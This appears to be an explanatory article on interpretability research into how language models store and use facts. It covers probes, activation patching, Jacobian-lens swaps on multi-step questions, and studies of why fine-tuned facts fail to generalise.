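A probe needs many examples to learn from, so a researcher can't train one on Halvorsen alone. Suppose she has fine-tuned a model on sentences about 600 invented architects, including Halvorsen, each randomly assigned to one of 60 cities. She could then take the following steps.

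1. She asks the model for each architect's birthplace and records the activations at the last token of the name, at layer 20 for example.
2. She sets aside 100 architects, including Halvorsen.
3. She trains the probe to predict the city from the activations of the other 500.
4. She applies the probe to the 100 it has not seen.

The usual probe is linear, which means that it only multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds up the results:

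probabilities of the 60 cities = softmax(W × h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns the 60 scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from information scattered across the activations.

By chance, the probe would get one or two of the 100 right. If it gets 75 right, the architects' birthplaces are present in the activations at that layer. If the same procedure does no better than chance on the original model, the fine-tuning put them there.

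But a probe might also read the number of letters in Halvorsen's name from the same activations, and that number has no bearing on the model's answer about where she was born. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information, and this limit also applies to the probe that Slocum and colleagues used to classify taught false statements as true. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, since the birthplace may be present at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

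### What patching shows

To find out whether activations affect the answer, the researcher has to change them. For this she needs a second architect from the training text whose name has the same number of tokens as the first architect's, say Tobias Renner, born in Nairobi.

1. She asks where Halvorsen was born, and the model answers "Lima".
2. She asks the same question about Renner and records the activations at his name.
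3. She asks about Halvorsen again, but at one layer she replaces the activations at her name with those recorded at Renner's.
4. She lets the remaining layers run and reads the answer.

If the model now outputs "Nairobi", the output depends on the activations she replaced. If it still outputs "Lima", the information that determines the output may already have moved to a later column.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, ran this test on Gemma-3-4B with questions about capitals. They gave the model a few examples followed by "Russia", and copied in activations from the same prompt with "Japan" instead. The model answered "Tokyo" when they did this at any layer up to 21. From layer 22 on it answered "Moscow", because the information needed for the answer had already passed to the later tokens.

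A successful patch can still be less informative than it seems. At the lowest layer, it does little more than put Renner's name in place of Halvorsen's, so an answer of "Nairobi" is no surprise. Higher up, the copied activations could contain "Nairobi" or just "Renner". The researcher can separate these by changing only the part of the activations that stands for the city. Zahedi and colleagues use this formula:

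new h = h − (h · old) × old + s × |h · old| × new

"Old" and "new" are directions of length 1 that stand for Lima and Nairobi. The product h · old measures how much "Lima" the activations contain. If this product is 3 and the strength s is 2, the edit removes 3 units of Lima and adds 6 units of Nairobi.

When the question asks for the birthplace, this edit may just make the model say the new word. A two-step question avoids that problem. If the researcher swaps Lima for Nairobi while the model is working out Halvorsen's country of birth, and the answer changes from "Peru" to "Kenya", the model must have used the city to reach its answer.

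### Locating a fact and editing it

Patching became a standard tool for studying facts after Kevin Meng and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* in 2022. They disrupted the activations for the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored activations one place at a time to see which made it answer correctly again. The middle layers at the last token of the subject mattered most. The team then developed ROME, a method that changes a fact by altering weights in those layers.

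In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues described how an answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. The early layers gather many attributes of the subject at its last token, the relation in the question reaches the final token, and attention then brings over the matching attribute. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, by an outside researcher Anthropic invited to comment, illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The activations at "Jordan" already contain "basketball", along with other attributes such as "Chicago", before the model reaches the word "sport". So if a probe finds "Lima" at Halvorsen's name, the model may have put it there regardless of the question. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) adds that, at the final token, the type of answer begins to control the output before the specific answer does. In the Halvorsen case, the model would select a birthplace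 as the type of answer before it selected Lima.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers picked out by this kind of tracing did not predict where editing works. We would expect them to if tracing showed where a fact is stored. Patching follows activations through a single run, but a fact is stored as a change in the weights, so evidence that an answer passes through layer 20 doesn't show that layer 20 holds the fact. This doesn't undermine premise (5), which is only that the answer depends on the fact, wherever the fact is stored.

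### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of a two-step question. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity representing Dallas being in Texas, which fed into separate activity representing Austin being the capital of Texas. This suggests that the model combined two facts rather than only recalling "Austin" as a memorised answer to that question. When the researchers replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento".

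So the answer to this question depended on the intermediate step, although a memorised link from Dallas to Austin may also have contributed. Anthropic says that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it displays may be a product of the tools. Interpreting the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a person several hours.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) made that last part much cheaper in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* by having GPT-5 mini label and group the parts of each traced path, for about five cents per question. They traced how Gemma-2-2B answered 100 questions about capitals and found the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing it made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely. The same was true of questions the model had got wrong, so a model can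 have the intermediate step and still answer wrongly.

In a broader follow-up test on newer models, Anthropic's Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens works like a ready-made probe for every word in the model's vocabulary. For each word and layer, it gives the direction in which a small push to the activations makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. When the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, they could read "spider" in the middle layers. After they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

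Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The intermediate step affected the answer in most cases. The remaining 30 to 46% are hard to interpret, because the model may have reached those answers some other way or the swap may have missed part of what the activations contained. The same swap from France to China also changed the answers to all three questions about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Swaps with other words often failed. In a wider test, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and did badly with numbers.

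The successes have a rival explanation. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* uses the example of asking for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might get Paris by combining a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital", without working out the country first. If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which the reviewer considers good evidence for two steps. But when the reviewer's team tried the method on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some questions.

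### Readable in two places, used in one

Zahedi and colleagues used the same lens to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-3-4B and added 45 other questions about American cities and 51 about cities elsewhere. The model answered only 25 of the American questions and 30 of the others correctly, and the researchers studied those. In many of its errors, the model stopped halfway, such as by answering "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

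In the Dallas question, "Texas" was readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last word of the prompt from layer 23. These readings alone don't establish that the model used both. The researchers then swapped the state or country for another at each position.

| Where they made the swap | American cities | Cities elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At the name of the city | 92% | 98% |
| At the last word of the prompt | At most 8% | At most 22% |

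Each percentage is the share of trials in which the model gave the capital of the new state or country. Random edits never produced that capital. On the Dallas question, the swap at the last word made the model say "California" instead of "Sacramento". So the information was present at both places, but the model worked out the capital only from the first.

For cities outside the United States, swapping the country changed the answer almost every time, which suggests that the model used the country to find the capital. The readings were misleading in another way here, because the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, as if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. Both routes may exist, and the edit, made at a strength of 4, may have overridden the direct one.

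Gurnee and colleagues found unused information in larger models too. When they gave Claude a passage in Spanish, they could read the word "Spanish" from its activations about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer when they asked it to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same activations can therefore affect one task but not another on the same text.

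The researchers also split the signal that a typical probe would use into two parts. For 90 two-step questions, they built a direction for each intermediate step from the average activations on prompts that implied it. They then separated the part of this direction made up of Jacobian-lens words from the rest. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the signal, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the first part. Most of what a probe picks up may therefore have little effect on the answer.

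Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the tasks that a model can often do without readable words. So if a model correctly names Halvorsen's birthplace but "Lima" never shows up in the lens, the researcher can't conclude that the model guessed.

### Facts that sit in the wrong layers

The models in these experiments mostly answered correctly. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Lu Dai and colleagues used patching to study failures. They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 facts from a biomedical database, and did the same with an academic one. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most 6% of questions about these facts.

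One pair of training questions asked which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question chained the two by asking which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. The models recalled nearly all the single facts but answered only 5 to 18% of the chained questions correctly.

They did much better, at 77 to 98%, when asked what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs. But each training question had that same answer, so a model could get it right by recalling either fact. A high score on questions that mention two facts doesn't show that the model combined them.

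To test whether the model still held the facts it had failed to give, Dai and colleagues copied its own activations from one layer to another, which adds no outside information. For the embryo question, they recorded the activations at "embryo" at one layer, inserted them at a different layer as the model processed the same question, and let it finish. They tried every pair of layers and counted a question as answered if any pair produced the right answer. The table shows the biomedical results for the Qwen2.5 models.

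| Condition | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Chained questions | 7.8% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
| Chained, with written reasoning | 13.2% | 28.8% | 39.0% |
| Chained, with activations from an unrelated question | 15.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| Chained, with the model's own activations moved | 44.0% | 54.2% | 50.4% |

The researchers conclude that the models had stored the facts but did not have them available in the middle layers, where the models combine facts. The most helpful interventions put activations from early or late layers into middle ones. Ordinary fine-tuning does little to correct this once the model can recall the fact. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the loss is only 0.001, so the next training step hardly changes the weights.

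### Choosing the layers afterwards

The bottom row of the table is an upper bound, because the researchers needed the right answer to know which move had worked. The pair of layers that worked could differ from question to question, and someone without the answer would not know which pair to pick.

Trying so many moves also makes lucky hits more likely. The smallest model has 28 layers, which allows 756 moves between two different layers. If each had a 0.05% chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the moves were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be:

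1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁷⁵⁶ = 0.31

The 0.05% is made up, and real moves are not independent, but a tiny chance per attempt can add up. The control with unrelated activations doesn't fully account for this, because the researchers copied those activations only into the same layer, which gave them 28 attempts per question instead of 756. Part of the difference between 15.0% and 44.0% therefore comes from the number of attempts.

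Other results make it unlikely that luck explains the whole effect. In a separate test on questions that a 7-billion-weight model had failed, moving activations at the entity's name scored 0.64, compared with 0.14 at a random token. The successful moves also clustered in particular layers. Much the same pairs of layers worked when the activations came from the single-fact training question instead of the chained one (correlation 0.80).

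A different worry is that late activations never appear in a middle layer during an ordinary run, so the model might respond to them there in a way that reveals little about how it normally works. The swaps in the Dallas experiments have a milder form of this problem, since they can add several times as much "California" as the "Texas" they remove. The lens directions are also only approximate, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that errors in them probably matter more when researchers use them to change a model than to read from it.

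### A remedy applied during training

Dai and colleagues partly answer both worries with a training method that involves no patching when the model is tested. While the model learns single facts, an extra term in the loss pulls the middle-layer activations at the entity's name towards the later ones:

loss = usual loss + λ × (distance between middle and late activations)² / (size of late activations)²

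λ sets how much the extra term counts. The researchers used the layer halfway up and the one three quarters of the way up. They chose this pair in a pilot on one model, kept the same proportions for the other three, and never trained on a chained question. With λ at 1, the scores on chained questions rose as follows.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 8.5% | 16.6% |
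| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.2% | 15.7% |

Recall of single facts stayed at about 98%. The improvement appeared in all twelve comparisons between runs with the same random seed, but applying the extra term to the tokens just before the entity's name had no effect. The remedy, a fixed change made without looking at the answers, can therefore help a model use facts it already recalls. This result is better evidence for the diagnosis than the much larger gains from choosing the best move afterwards.

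It also suggests that the diagnosis is incomplete. By the end of training, the middle and late activations at the entity's name were nearly identical on chained questions too, yet the models still failed at least four in five of them. Either much of the gain from patching came from picking the best layers for each question, or different facts need different layers. The direction of the pull may also matter less than the researchers' account implies. In the pilot, pulling a middle layer towards an earlier one raised the score from 10.2% to 15.9%, although pulling it towards a slightly earlier layer still ruined the model's recall.

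### Paris, Europe and the crab

The models in that experiment recalled nearly everything, so their recall scores could not predict which facts they would be able to use. Mehri and Schütze looked for a better way to distinguish active facts, which a model can build on, from inert ones. They examined the models' activations before any fine-tuning.

The researchers relabelled the answers to relations that the models had already learned, such as the continent of each place. If Europe becomes "crab", the answer for both Paris and Munich is "crab". They presented this as the content of a novel in which every place has an animal emblem, so that the model would not be learning something false about the world. They fine-tuned it on the emblems of some places, such as Paris, without mentioning continents, then used a new wording to ask for the emblems of others, such as Munich. All the models perfectly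 learned the emblems they were trained on. To get Munich right, a model had to use what it had already stored about Munich.

The researchers did this with 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights, and took three measurements for each relation:

- Recall was how often the original model chose the right continent from the list of possible ones.
- Linear readability was how well a linear probe could predict the continent from the original model's activations at the place name. They scored it on places the probe had not been trained on and subtracted what it would get by always giving the most common answer.
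- Generalisation was how often the fine-tuned model gave the right emblem for places left out of the fine-tuning.

Within each model, generalisation across the 70 relations correlated more strongly with linear readability (0.87 to 0.92) than with recall (0.63 to 0.74). Relations that a model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable. When the researchers controlled for readability, the correlation between recall and generalisation fell to between 0.40 and 0.58. When they controlled for recall, the correlation between readability and generalisation was still 0.79 to 0.86.

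The correlation between readability and generalisation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall and for three differences between relations that might have explained it, namely the number of possible answers, the number of examples to learn from and how famous the places were. They used counts from a large public collection of text to estimate how often each name had appeared in a model's training data. The correlation also barely changed when they repeated the experiment on one model with thirteen other kinds of label instead of animals.

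### Why recall was the weaker predictor

A simplified model with a single layer shows how a relation can be easy to recall but hard to build on. Suppose one training step teaches the model that the emblem of Paris is the crab. The change in the score for "crab" when the model is asked about Munich is:

change = η × (1 − p) × (h for Paris · h for Munich)

η is the learning rate, p is the probability the model gave to "crab" for Paris before the step, and each h is the list of activations for a place. If Paris is (1, 0.2), Munich is (1, −0.1) and Tokyo is (−1, 0.3), the product is 0.98 for Munich and −0.94 for Tokyo. The step therefore makes "crab" more likely for Munich and less likely for Tokyo, although the model was trained only on Paris.

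Now suppose the activations are (1, 0, 0) for Paris, (0, 1, 0) for Munich and (0, 0, 1) for Tokyo. The model can still recall every continent by linking each place to its answer separately, as a look-up table does. But the products are all zero, so learning about Paris does not change the model's answer for Munich. A recall test would not distinguish the two arrangements, but a probe trained on some European cities and tested on others would. Mehri and Schütze changed all the weights of much larger networks, so this is only a sketch of what may happen in them.

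The models' mistakes are consistent with these findings. The researchers translated 37,571 wrong emblems back into the answers they stood for, and compared these with the answers that the probe and the original model had ranked highest. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's errors among the places. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Neither ranking explains most of the errors, even when the two are combined.

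The comparison with recall is somewhat uneven, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both learn from some places and then have to sort others that share the same answers, while the recall test involves no such step. Even so, the probe saw only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so its success shows that the arrangement of existing facts affects what a model can learn from new ones, or at least correlates with something that does. Mehri and Schütze did not test whether readability is the cause by making a relation easier to read and checking whether the model then generalised better.
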